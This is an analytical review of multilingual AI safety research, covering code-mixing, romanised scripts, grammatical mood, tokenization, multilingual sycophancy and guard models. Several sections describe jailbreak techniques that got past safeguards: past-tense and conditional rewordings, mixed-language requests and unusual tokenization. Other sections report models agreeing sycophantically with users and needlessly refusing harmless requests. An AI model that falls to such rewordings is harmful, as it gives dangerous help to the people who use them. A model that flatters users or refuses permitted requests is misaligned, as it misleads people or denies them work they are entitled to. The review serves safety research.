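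The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the researchers generated them with more randomness, so voice may not explain the whole gap. Missing facts can't explain it all either, because in the 84 cases where the version about money and work happened to contain the entire original text, accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice.

Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. The gap halved when each model first rewrote the account as a clinical note and then answered from the note. The models could therefore extract much of the medical content when asked, but didn't use it well when they answered directly. Rewriting is also risky, because 34% of the notes made from patients' accounts gave an age the patient hadn't stated.

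Other simulations suggest that a patient's mood matters less than how clearly they explain themselves. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models diagnosed less accurately when simulated patients spoke broken language, and the patient's education level had the largest effect. *DischargeSim* (2025) found that anxious patients got more supportive explanations, but accuracy and completeness stayed fairly stable.

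None of these studies tested medical advice in a regional dialect. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier work in which models associated African American English with racial stereotypes, which is a good reason to run such a test.

### Hindi in Latin letters

Many people in India type their languages in Latin letters instead of the native script, with no fixed spelling. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn babies that people had sent to an Indian health organisation. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. The models had to sort messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and those too vague to judge. These are the averages for four of the best models:

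| Model's decision | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised an emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Called an emergency a non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Called an emergency too vague to judge | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Recognised a non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Called a non-emergency an emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Called a non-emergency too vague to judge | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The most dangerous error, classing an emergency as a non-emergency, was less common when messages were written in Latin letters. The models more often classed these messages as not giving enough information. For example, one message read *8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye*, meaning "what should and shouldn't I do in the eighth month". GPT-4o classed it as too vague, but classed a similar question in Marathi script as a non-emergency.

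The harm this does depends on what happens to the message next. If a chatbot replies by asking about symptoms, the delay may be only a minute. If the message goes into a queue for staff to read later, a woman in an emergency could wait for hours.

People who write in Latin letters might also have different problems or write less clearly. To rule this out, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into both scripts. The models' combined accuracy score (F1) was still 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters. The researchers also had GPT-4o convert the real Latin-letter messages into native script. Its own score then rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above its 78.5 on messages originally in native script. GPT-4o may have corrected spelling in the process, but it could evidently read most of the messages. As with the rewritten patient accounts, the model did better when it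 restated the message before judging it.

Safety filters also have trouble with this kind of writing, as Sabadin and colleagues found with hateful messages in Hindi. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of research on mixed languages, reports that irregular spelling can hide toxic messages from filters.

### Mixing languages

The Hindi question above contains the English word "month". Bilingual people mix languages like this all the time, but many safety tests treat mixing as an attack. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an early test in which mixed-language requests got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 67% of the time and GPT-4 40% of the time, though those figures are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues describe another early test, in which combining up to ten languages in a single request led to 46.7% more successful attacks than using English.

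Hardly anyone mixes ten languages when talking. *Minionese* (2026) uses just two, but it switches out of English only for the words that distinguish a request from a harmless one. Such tests help researchers study deliberate attacks, but they provide little evidence about how models respond to someone who switches between Yoruba and English out of habit.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more natural mixtures. A model combined English with each of six African languages, following examples by native speakers, and people corrected the results. The team also tested requests written entirely in seven African languages. They separated refusals from off-target answers, which usually meant that the tested model hadn't understood the request. The table compares English with the African languages for some of the newer models.

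| Model | Harmful: English, African | Refused: English, African | Off target: English, African |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8%, 9.3% | 90.7%, 83.1% | 3.5%, 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9%, 32.6% | 81.0%, 43.4% | 5.0%, 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1%, 2.4% | 76.0%, 53.6% | 21.9%, 44.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9%, 11.6% | 78.7%, 78.1% | 3.4%, 10.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers more than twice as often in the African languages, while Grok 4.3 did worst in English, as Grok models did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Mixing in English reduced off-target answers but did not consistently raise the rate of harmful ones. The English words probably help a model understand the request, as with Nigerian Pidgin, but understanding the request makes it better able to refuse as well as to comply.

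The results are less certain for languages with less text or a less widely supported script, because the automatic judge agreed with native speakers less often in those languages. The researchers also removed some requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which probably makes that model look less safe than it is.

Requests in mixed languages can also get past filters that run separately from the model. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected image requests that participants had written in their own mixtures of languages, and tested them on two filters. One filter passed 2.1% of the requests but flagged their English translations, and the other did the same for 5.3%. These are percentages of all the requests, including those a filter would pass in either form. If the second filter flagged a fifth of the English translations, for example, about a quarter of those requests would have passed in their mixed-language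 form.

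## Can grammar and word structure change a refusal?

A language model's decision to refuse a request depends partly on the request's grammatical form. A speaker can ask for the same thing with a command ("Explain how to make bread"), a question ("How do people make bread?") or a conditional ("If someone wanted to make bread, how would they do it?").

Early evidence that grammar can change a refusal came from changing the tense of English requests. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o gave harmful help with 1% of the original requests and 57% of the reworded ones, rising to 88% with 20 attempts at each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all the originals but gave harmful help with 53% of the reworded requests over 20 attempts. Questions about the future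 worked less often (61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude), perhaps because models treat questions about the past as questions about history. Developers have since replaced all these models.

The researchers could train this weakness out of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the model then refused harmless requests more often. When past-tense requests paired with refusals made up 2% of the extra training examples, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the refusal rate for harmless but sensitive-sounding requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused 22% of these harmless requests.

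### Commands, questions and conditions

The rewording in that experiment changed two things at once, because the original requests were commands and the new ones were questions. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the two by putting 100 harmful English commands into seven other forms and testing them on 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model had its highest attack success rate on conditions, between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B) above its rate on commands. Bigger models were not reliably safer, since the gap was wider in the larger model in three of the eight families.

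These rates count a request as successful if any of ten attempts produced harmful help, which can make a modest weakness look severe. A request with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model the team studied more closely, the gap between commands and conditions was 60 points with ten attempts but only 24 when the model gave its single most likely answer. The smaller figure is closer to what happens when someone asks once. The automatic judge may also have missed some harmful answers. In nine of its ten disagreements with a human annotator, it labelled an answer a refusal when the annotator thought the model had complied.

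The team also reworded 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. The table shows how Gemma-2-2B handled both sets, with one answer per request.

| Form of the request | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Condition | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Noun phrase | 21 | 13 | 34 |
| Question, present tense | 11 | 16 | 27 |
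| Question, past tense | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Question, future tense | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Question, passive | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Changing a command to a present-tense question added 11 harmful answers, and changing that question to the past tense added six more. So in this model, tense accounts for only about a third of the total increase.

The last column suggests that grammar mostly affects how strict the model is. Requests phrased as conditions led to 24 more harmful answers than commands but 17 fewer needless refusals, so total errors rose only from 25 to 32. The model was therefore not much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when they were phrased as conditions. Similar totals do not mean similar danger, though, because a harmful answer can matter far more than a needless refusal.

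Models can therefore refuse honest speakers who use blunt commands. Gemma refused a quarter of the harmless requests phrased as commands, about three times the rate for those phrased as conditions. The phrasing seems to matter only when a request sounds dangerous, because three other models refused at most 1% of a separate set of everyday commands.

### Does the command itself trigger refusal?

Models might answer requests phrased as conditions because they fail to recognise harm in a less familiar form. To check, Klerings and colleagues built a classifier on the models' internal activity, similar to the harmfulness direction described earlier. They built it from commands and applied it to the other forms. Its accuracy stayed at around 70% in every form, even where attack success varied widely. Rewording evidently didn't make the harm much harder to detect, although 70% is only modestly better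 than the 50% expected from guessing.

The team then searched Gemma-2-2B's internal activity for patterns, called features, that were stronger for commands than for conditions and that would increase refusal if strengthened. The best candidate was an early-layer feature that an automatic tool had labelled as relating to commands. Across the seven other forms, the model had answered 97 of 700 harmful requests. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model refused all 97. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount made the model refuse only 18% of the time.

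This shows that the feature can cause refusal, but the comparison with random features is biased in its favour. The researchers picked the feature partly because it would increase refusal, and set its strength high enough to push the model past the point where it normally refuses. They applied neither condition to the random features. A fairer test would compare it with features that push equally hard towards refusal but are unrelated to grammar.

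Weakening the feature had a smaller effect. Gemma complied with 23 of 100 harmful commands it had previously refused, and only eight of those answers contained anything harmful. In one of the harmless answers, it responded to a request for hateful writing with a reflection on what the world would lose. The model must therefore use other signs of harm as well as the form of the sentence. Similar features in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave comparable results.

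### What varied training can fix

Klerings and colleagues trace the problem to an excess of commands in training data. In three open post-training datasets, between 59% and 87% of the English prompts ended in a command and the rest in a question. But the size of this imbalance doesn't predict how severe the problem is. Apertus had the most balanced data for supervised fine-tuning (59% commands), yet Apertus 8B had the widest gap of all. The safety examples for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 were also more balanced than the rest of their training data, and both families still had the problem.

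A training experiment provides better evidence. The team fine-tuned three copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on the same ordinary instructions. One copy got no safety examples, one got safety examples phrased as commands, and one got safety examples in varied forms. The table shows attack success over ten attempts.

| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
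| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Condition | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Average | 66% | 41% | 12% |

Varied training reduced the worst-case rate from 85% to 23%, the rate for commands. The paper describes the fall as 85% to 8%, but that is the change for conditions. The average fell by more than two-thirds, and the model did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

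The rise for commands from 0% to 23% is a real drawback because people often phrase requests as commands. The researchers think it happened partly because the varied set contained fewer refused commands. If so, a developer could avoid it by adding the new forms without removing any commands. The comparison also leaves out over-refusal, which rose sharply when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests.

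In the first column, the model trained without safety examples still gave harmful help with 90% of conditions and 38% of commands, so command-heavy safety examples can't have created the whole gap. They widened it from 52 points to 85 by eliminating harmful answers to commands while barely changing the rate for conditions. The original 52 points must come from another source, such as pretraining or the ordinary instructions.

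### Would this happen in other languages?

Both studies used only English requests, so it is a hypothesis that grammatical mood affects refusals in other languages. The command feature may work in any language the model understands if it responds to the idea of being told to do something, but it may not if it responds to an English pattern, such as a sentence that starts with a verb.

Some languages also mark commands less clearly than English does. In casual Korean, *meogeo* can mean "I'm eating", "are you eating?" or "eat!", and listeners rely on intonation to tell them apart. Turkish can express a condition with a short suffix, so *alırım* means "I take" and *alırsam* means "if I take". If the English result also holds in Turkish, adding that suffix could change a refusal, provided the model distinguishes the two forms.

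A fair test would need native speakers to write each request in several forms, because translation software can change the grammatical mood of a sentence. For example, it turned part of the Bengali cancer booklet into an instruction to the patient.

### Negation inside a word

Like the Swahili prefix *si*, a suffix can reverse a word's meaning. In Turkish, *al* means "take" and *alma* means "don't take". But *-ma* also turns verbs into nouns, so *alma* can mean "taking". *İlacı alma* is "Don't take the medicine", while *İlacı alma zamanı geldi* is "It's time to take the medicine". Speakers stress the first syllable of *alma* for the negative and the second for the noun. Writing doesn't show the stress, so readers must work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

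Models face an extra difficulty because they don't receive whole words. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into pieces, or *tokens*, mostly by keeping common strings of letters together. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) compared tokenizers' splits with the boundaries between meaningful parts of words. A Turkish tokenizer found 34% of these boundaries, while an English one found 62%. About three-quarters of the Turkish tokenizer's splits were in the right place, so its main fault was leaving parts stuck together.

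A perfect tokenizer would not determine which meaning of *alma* is intended, since *al* + *ma* is the correct split for both meanings. It would only make the suffix easier for the model to identify.

Evidence from English suggests that models can often recognise a negation even when the tokenizer doesn't separate the negative prefix or suffix from the rest of the word. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) tested words such as "unintended" and "effortless". Even the best tokenizer kept the prefix or suffix as a separate piece in only about 75% of them. GPT-4 and two other models still recognised most of the negations, and the researchers found no significant correlation between correct splitting and correct answers. Of GPT-4's 235 errors, only 17% involved ordinary negations such as "immortal", while 42% involved words such as "detach" and "downstairs",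 which reverse an action or direction and which many people wouldn't call negative.

Splitting did have some effect. Accuracy rose in all three models when the researchers hyphenated the words, as in "un-intended", which kept the prefix from merging with the letters after it. The models also did much worse on invented words with negative prefixes or suffixes, even though the tokenizers split those correctly. Many of the errors came from prefixes that are negative only in some words, such as *re-*, but the result also suggests that models rely partly on having seen the whole word before. Having seen the word helps with "unintended" but would help less in Turkish, where one verb can have thousands of forms, many of which a model will have seen rarely or never.

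In medicine, missing a negation could lead a patient to take a drug they should avoid. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* tested a rule-based program that searches doctors' notes for negative words to determine whether a patient has a condition. Some of its errors came from words with two uses. The Swedish word *icke* means "not" or "non-", but in the test notes it occurred only in names such as *icke allergisk astma* (non-allergic asthma), a disease the patient did have. These names accounted for 10% of the sentences the program wrongly marked as negative. The word *utan*, which can mean "without" or "but", accounted for another 5%.

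A language model uses the whole sentence, so it should make fewer errors of this kind. It is hard to say how often machine translation reverses a medical instruction, because studies tend not to count such errors separately. For example, Martos and colleagues broke down the clinically impactful errors in discharge instructions by language but not by grammatical cause.

### Tokenizer fertility

Researchers often measure how finely a tokenizer splits a language by *fertility*, the average number of tokens per word. A tokenizer that splits 100 words into 250 tokens has a fertility of 2.5. Fertility doesn't show whether the tokens match the meaningful parts of a word. In *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)*, Raja (2026) gives the example of the Turkish word *evlerinden* ("from their houses"), which consists of *ev*, *ler*, *in* and *den*. A tokenizer may split it into *evle* and *rinden*, which is a low fertility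 of 2, but neither token is a meaningful part of the word.

Raja's working paper, which proposes a new tokenizer for languages like Tamil, lists these figures for existing ones:

| Language | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Hindi | 2.67 | 1.96 | 1.65 |
| Tamil | 12.39 | 4.19 | 3.17 |
| Malayalam | 16.26 | 5.88 | 3.52 |

Llama 3.1's fertility of 12.39 tokens per word in Tamil mostly reflects how few Tamil pieces its tokenizer has, and much less the grammar of Tamil. Tamil's long words can't explain the figure, because the words in Raja's sample from Tamil Wikipedia average only about ten characters. Llama 3.1 must therefore often split a single character into several bytes, the units in which computers store text. GPT-4o needs about a quarter as many tokens for Tamil.

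*IndicSafe* tried to rule out poor script coverage as a cause of safety differences between South Asian languages. It ran 5,000 prompts through the IndicBERT and XLM-R tokenizers, which recognised all the text and produced only about 1.3 and 1.5 tokens per word. But the chatbots in the study don't use these tokenizers. Also, a tokenizer that can fall back on bytes can represent any character, even when it splits the word badly.

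### Agreeing with users in 38 languages

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that tokenizers affect safety, in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They tested six open models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The tests covered 33 topics, from diets to illegal activities, in 38 languages.

The researchers scored prewritten replies instead of having the models write answers. In one example, a user who has started eating only meat asks whether plants are mostly toxic to people. The researchers wrote one reply that agrees and another that recommends a balanced diet. They then calculated the probability each model assigned to the tokens of each reply, averaged over the reply's length. If the agreeing reply scored higher, they counted the result as sycophantic.

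| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 "zero-shot" languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The "zero-shot" languages are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which the paper describes as virtually absent from standard instruction training. In all six models, the rate was much higher in these languages than in high-resource ones.

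But a model that could not tell the two replies apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time, and the six rates in the last column average 48%. Mistral's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% may therefore come more from losing the ability to distinguish the replies than from a stronger tendency to agree. The rise was almost the same for safety-critical topics (28.8 points) as for neutral ones (29.0). Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure to give dangerous topics extra protection, but a general failure to understand the language would produce the same pattern.

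Guessing can't explain the worst cases, in which some models preferred the agreeing reply to safety-critical prompts more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Repetition might explain them. In the diet example, the agreeing reply reuses more of the user's words, including "toxic". A model that knows little Lao can still predict a word it has just seen, which would raise the agreeing reply's score. The effect could be larger if the repeated words are split into many easily predicted tokens. The study reports no check for an effect of repetition.

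### Is the tokenizer to blame?

Shah and colleagues found that general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen had higher rates of agreement in languages with higher fertility (more tokens per word). They conclude that poor tokenization causes the failure. But their evidence is a correlation, which weak safety training could also explain, because languages with little training text tend to have both high fertility and weak safety training.

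They cite Sarvam-M, a model with an efficient tokenizer for Indian languages, as causal evidence. Its rate was no higher in the low-resource group, which is mostly Indian languages, than in high-resource languages, but it rose to 56.8% in the zero-shot languages. However, Sarvam-M's developers also trained it on more text in Indian languages, so the tokenizer may not explain the difference.

Their measure of fertility has a problem too, because it counts anything between two spaces as a word. Writers of Khmer, Lao and Burmese put spaces between phrases rather than words. If a phrase contains six words and each word becomes two tokens, the measured fertility is 12 instead of 2. This inflates the figures for three of the five zero-shot languages, but also for Chinese, Japanese and Thai in the high-resource group, so the overall effect on the correlation is unclear. *Evaluating Morphological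 Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) describes a measure that avoids this problem by counting the tokens needed for the same text in each language.

The paper also argues that language family and script affect agreement, because adding them to a regression raised R², the share of the variation that it explains. But adding predictors can never lower R², and this regression had many predictors for only 38 languages, which come from ten families and use 18 scripts. Thirteen of the languages each use a script that no other language in the sample uses, so the regression can fit them perfectly, whatever their rates.

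If every family and script had its own term, together they would add 23 independent predictors to the resource groups. At that point, 35 would be enough to fit all the languages exactly. Labels assigned at random would therefore be expected to explain about 23/35 of the variation that the resource groups left unexplained. For Mistral, the resource groups explained 67.2%, so the expected gain from random labels would be:

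(1 − 0.672) × 23/35 ≈ 0.22

The actual gain was 0.20. In the other five models, the gain was also about what random labels would produce, or smaller. So the regression gives no evidence that language family or script matters.

### Changing only the tokenizer

A causal test has to change only the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) did this with 14 small models, all trained on the same mix of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text. They asked the models simple questions, then repeated the questions with changes made by native speakers, such as typing errors, missing accents and different word forms.

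On average, the models lost 24% of their original accuracy. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost the least (17%), although that tokenizer's vocabulary came entirely from English text. The ByT5 tokenizer makes every byte a separate token, so it has the highest fertility (tokens per word). Its model still lost only 22%. Neither fertility nor vocabulary size explained the differences. The researchers suspect consistency matters more, because TokenMonster tends to split a word the same way wherever it appears.

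Outside English, changing word forms caused an average loss of only 4%, compared with 21% for typing errors and other noise. But Turkish made up 15% of the training text, so these models handled it far better than most models handle a low-resource language.

Models can also handle familiar text that has been split into unusual tokens. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) found that models kept up to 93.4% of their usual performance when the text was split at random, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this ability varies between languages.

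None of these experiments measured refusals. Altıntaş and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which splitting the same text into tokens in unusual ways bypassed models' safety training and two guard models, which shows that tokenization alone can change a refusal. Users normally can't choose how software splits their words, but a typing error or a missing space can change the split.

Splitting words at their meaningful boundaries has little connection with how well models perform. Arnett and colleagues found that, across 70 languages, correct boundaries explained at most 2.4% of the variation in performance, and the relationship was slightly negative. They tested general language tasks, not safety, and had to leave out Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic, which often change a word's meaning by changing the vowels inside it.

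Poelman and colleagues list reasons why such studies keep reaching different conclusions. Researchers choose different languages, group unlike languages together, and compare models with different tokenizers, amounts of text and performance measures. Even grouping languages by word structure can mislead. Hungarian and Turkish both build long words from chains of suffixes, but the Hungarian tokenizer found 70% of the boundaries between word parts, about twice the Turkish figure. The Turkish test used a different word list, which may account for some of the difference. The Portuguese tokenizer found only 22%, although Portuguese words usually have fewer parts.

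Lower fertility (fewer tokens per word) isn't always better. In tests on Irish, Adkins, Walsh and colleagues (2026) found in *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* that the tokenizer that split words most finely also matched their meaningful parts most often. A developer who chose a tokenizer only for its low fertility could end up with one that hides prefixes and suffixes inside longer pieces.

Researchers could use the 14 TokSuite models to test whether any of this matters for safety. The models have had no safety training, so researchers could give them all the same examples of refusals and compare how they respond to harmful and harmless requests in Turkish. If the test included pairs of sentences that differ only in a suffix such as *-ma*, it would also show whether the models understood the requests.

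## What makes models safer in low-resource languages?

Someone who wants to make a chatbot safer in Lao can add a guard model that knows Lao, translate each request into English and check the translation, or retrain the chatbot. Two other methods take less work, though neither teaches a model a language it barely understands. Aziz and colleagues raised refusals by resetting the threshold with 64 examples per language, and Klerings and colleagues raised them by varying the grammar of the safety training.

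Any of these systems can catch more harm by flagging more requests. Sabadin and colleagues warn that when a low-resource language lacks the data to tell harm from ordinary speech, flagging more silences more of its speakers. A fair comparison of remedies therefore also needs to count the harmless requests that were wrongly flagged, but many studies don't report these separately.

### Guard models for particular languages

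Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, built a guard model for nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese. They fine-tuned a chatbot model that already knew the region's languages on about 1,480 English prompts and their translations. In a test covering those languages and English, the guard caught 97% of harmful prompts, compared with 49% for LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta. Its precision was 99%, meaning that 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. The test had 97,011 harmful prompts and 169,433 harmless ones, so the number of false alarms was about:

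0.972 × 97,011 × (1 / 0.989 − 1) ≈ 1,050

The guard wrongly flagged only 0.6% of the harmless prompts. But these were everyday instructions from a general dataset, while the harmful prompts came from safety datasets. The guard also trained on prompts from the same sources. Its false alarm rate would probably be higher on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Better language coverage explains little of the new guard's improvement over LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard caught 59% of plain harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, so closing that gap would add about nine points, but the new guard gained 48. Most of the gain probably came from learning what these datasets count as harmful.

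Shan and colleagues translated all of the prompts from English with Google Translate, although Lemofouet and colleagues describe them as partly local in their August 2026 review. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to make translated data more local. They used one language model to find English examples tied to a particular culture and another to rewrite them for a different culture. They then used Google Translate to translate the results into eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The table shows the average F1 score for harmful content on eight tests.

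| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| English only | 64.2 |
| With translations | 81.7 |
| With translations and cultural rewriting | 82.8 |
| With jailbreak examples and quality filtering as well | 84.2 |

Translation added 17.5 F1 points, and cultural rewriting added only 1.1. This is a weak test of whether local knowledge matters, because the rewriting was sometimes superficial and several of the tests were translations. The F1 scores also don't show whether the guard flagged fewer harmless requests.

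LionGuard 2, a guard model from Singapore's government technology agency, was trained mostly on text written by local people. Of the 26,207 texts used, 78% came from Singaporean online forums, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and other languages (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *LionGuard 2*). An OpenAI model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small classifier is trained on those lists. Retraining the classifier takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning LlamaGuard to similar accuracy took 16 hours on a specialised chip.

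Guards trained only on local comments had an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for those trained only on public English datasets and 81.5 for those trained on both. Most of the tests were Singaporean, so this mainly shows that a guard should be trained on the kind of text it will check.

### When translated training data does damage

The Singapore team also had GPT-4o mini translate its local comments into Malay and Tamil. Adding these translations to the training data made the guard worse on all three Tamil tests.

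| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local comments and English datasets (final version) | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Local comments only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Local comments with Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

The guard did better in Tamil after training on original English text, but worse after training on text translated into Tamil. After reading some of the translations, Tan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o mini had softened the insults or missed the context. If a hateful comment becomes polite in translation but keeps its "harmful" label, the guard learns to classify polite Tamil as harmful.

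Translations may have helped CultureGuard because its source text was plainer than forum slang and Google Translate didn't refuse or tone down harmful material. Joshi and colleagues also translated examples back into English and discarded those whose safety label had changed. Their eight languages didn't include Tamil, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered most.

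Even the final version of LionGuard 2 correctly judged only 41% of 108 Tamil test cases written by native speakers, some of them deliberately tricky. Since 72 of the cases were harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have scored 67%. The paper also reports that one part of the guard "over-predicts" harm in about 4% of cases, but this counts disagreements between two parts of the guard and isn't a false alarm rate.

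### Translating requests into English

A developer without local training data can translate each message into English and run an English classifier on it. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Translate, then Detect*, using toxic and harmless comments written by people in 17 languages. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier for the original text in 13 of 16 languages. The translation approach had an advantage because there were more combinations to choose from, but it still did better in 12 of 16 languages when both approaches used the same classifier.

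Translation outperformed classifiers trained on the same kind of local text in only three of the seven languages that had such a classifier. Translation is a reasonable fallback, but good local data is usually better.

Translation also helped more in languages with more text, because the translations were better, so it could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. Lemofouet and colleagues report that translation works better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages, but they do not mention this pattern.

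Translation loses some of the meaning. Many slurs and taboos have no direct English equivalent, and a translator can make a harmful request harmless, as when "hot-wire" a car became "warm" a car in Bengali. Chatbots used as translators sometimes refuse to translate toxic comments, so the classifier never receives them. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 for translation made it refuse less often in every language, but could lower the accuracy of toxicity detection in languages with less text.

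Bell and colleagues mainly measured how well each system ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, which doesn't show how often a system would wrongly flag harmless comments. To find out, a developer would have to choose a flagging threshold for each language and measure the rate of wrongly flagged comments at that threshold.

### Teaching a model to refuse

A model can also learn to refuse by imitating another model's answers. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues collected OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three small open models on those answers. They tested the models on the requests Deng and colleagues had translated. The first three columns below show the share of requests that got harmful answers.

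| Model | Before training | After training on all answers | After training on plain refusals only | Maths score, before and after plain refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4%, 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6%, 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1%, 87.7% |

Training on all the answers raised Gemma's rate by 16.6 percentage points. Qwen's smaller rise was also statistically significant, but Llama's could be due to chance. A language model that sorted o1-mini's answers labelled 57% as plain refusals and 33% as borderline. Some borderline answers discussed violent history carefully or steered a role-play away from danger. A small model that imitates such answers may learn to discuss dangerous subjects without learning where to stop.

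Removing these answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training. Gemma was still more than twice as likely to give harmful help as before training, so the borderline answers can't be its only problem. The researchers think that training on a narrow set of examples also made the models forget some of their earlier safety training, which fits the drop in maths scores.

The tests didn't include harmless requests. A model trained only on refusals may well refuse more of everything, so Llama and Qwen could have improved partly by refusing more requests overall, including those from honest users.

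Before training, Qwen gave unusable answers to 87% of the harmful requests in Swahili. Training on all the answers made it more fluent, and harmful answers rose by about as much as unusable ones fell.

### Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones

*MSafeTemp*, the dataset released with *How I Aligned Your Model*, is meant to teach models to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Software replaces the words that make a request harmful with a blank, as in "Where can I buy [substance]?" A language model can translate this without refusing. It then fills the blank in the new language, once with something dangerous and once with something harmless, like flour. The two requests differ by only a word or two, so a model can't tell them apart by their general style. Some versions use local people, places or groups.

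The paper reports that training on this data makes models more resistant to attacks and less likely to refuse harmless requests in several languages. But the harmless examples need more checking, because safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. Training on the disputed "harmless" examples could teach a model to answer requests it should refuse.

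The pairs also show that some models with low attack rates refuse many harmless requests. Qwen-27B and gpt-oss each gave harmful answers to 0.4% of translated requests across 60 languages, but gpt-oss refused 31.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 3.5% for Qwen. A newer version of Apertus-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the old one (1.9% compared with 10.1%) but refused more harmless requests (25.1% compared with 10.2%). The true rates of over-refusal are probably lower, since some of the "harmless" requests weren't clearly harmless. But that can't explain the difference between Qwen and gpt-oss, which received the same requests.

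### Carrying safety over from English

Developers can also try to make a model as safe in every language as it is in its best one. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to a harmful one in different languages. If the safe answer scores five points higher in English but only one point higher in Swahili, training pushes the Swahili gap towards five.

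They report that this worked better than existing methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models without reducing general ability in other languages. But a model can keep its general ability and still refuse too often. If it wrongly prefers to refuse an innocent question in English, it could also learn to refuse it in Swahili.

Zhao and colleagues justify copying from the dominant language by arguing that safety rules are universal. That argument is reasonable for requests for help with violence, but less so for local taboos, which the English version of the model may not reflect. Copying from English would also be a poor choice for models such as Grok, which gave harmful answers most often in English.

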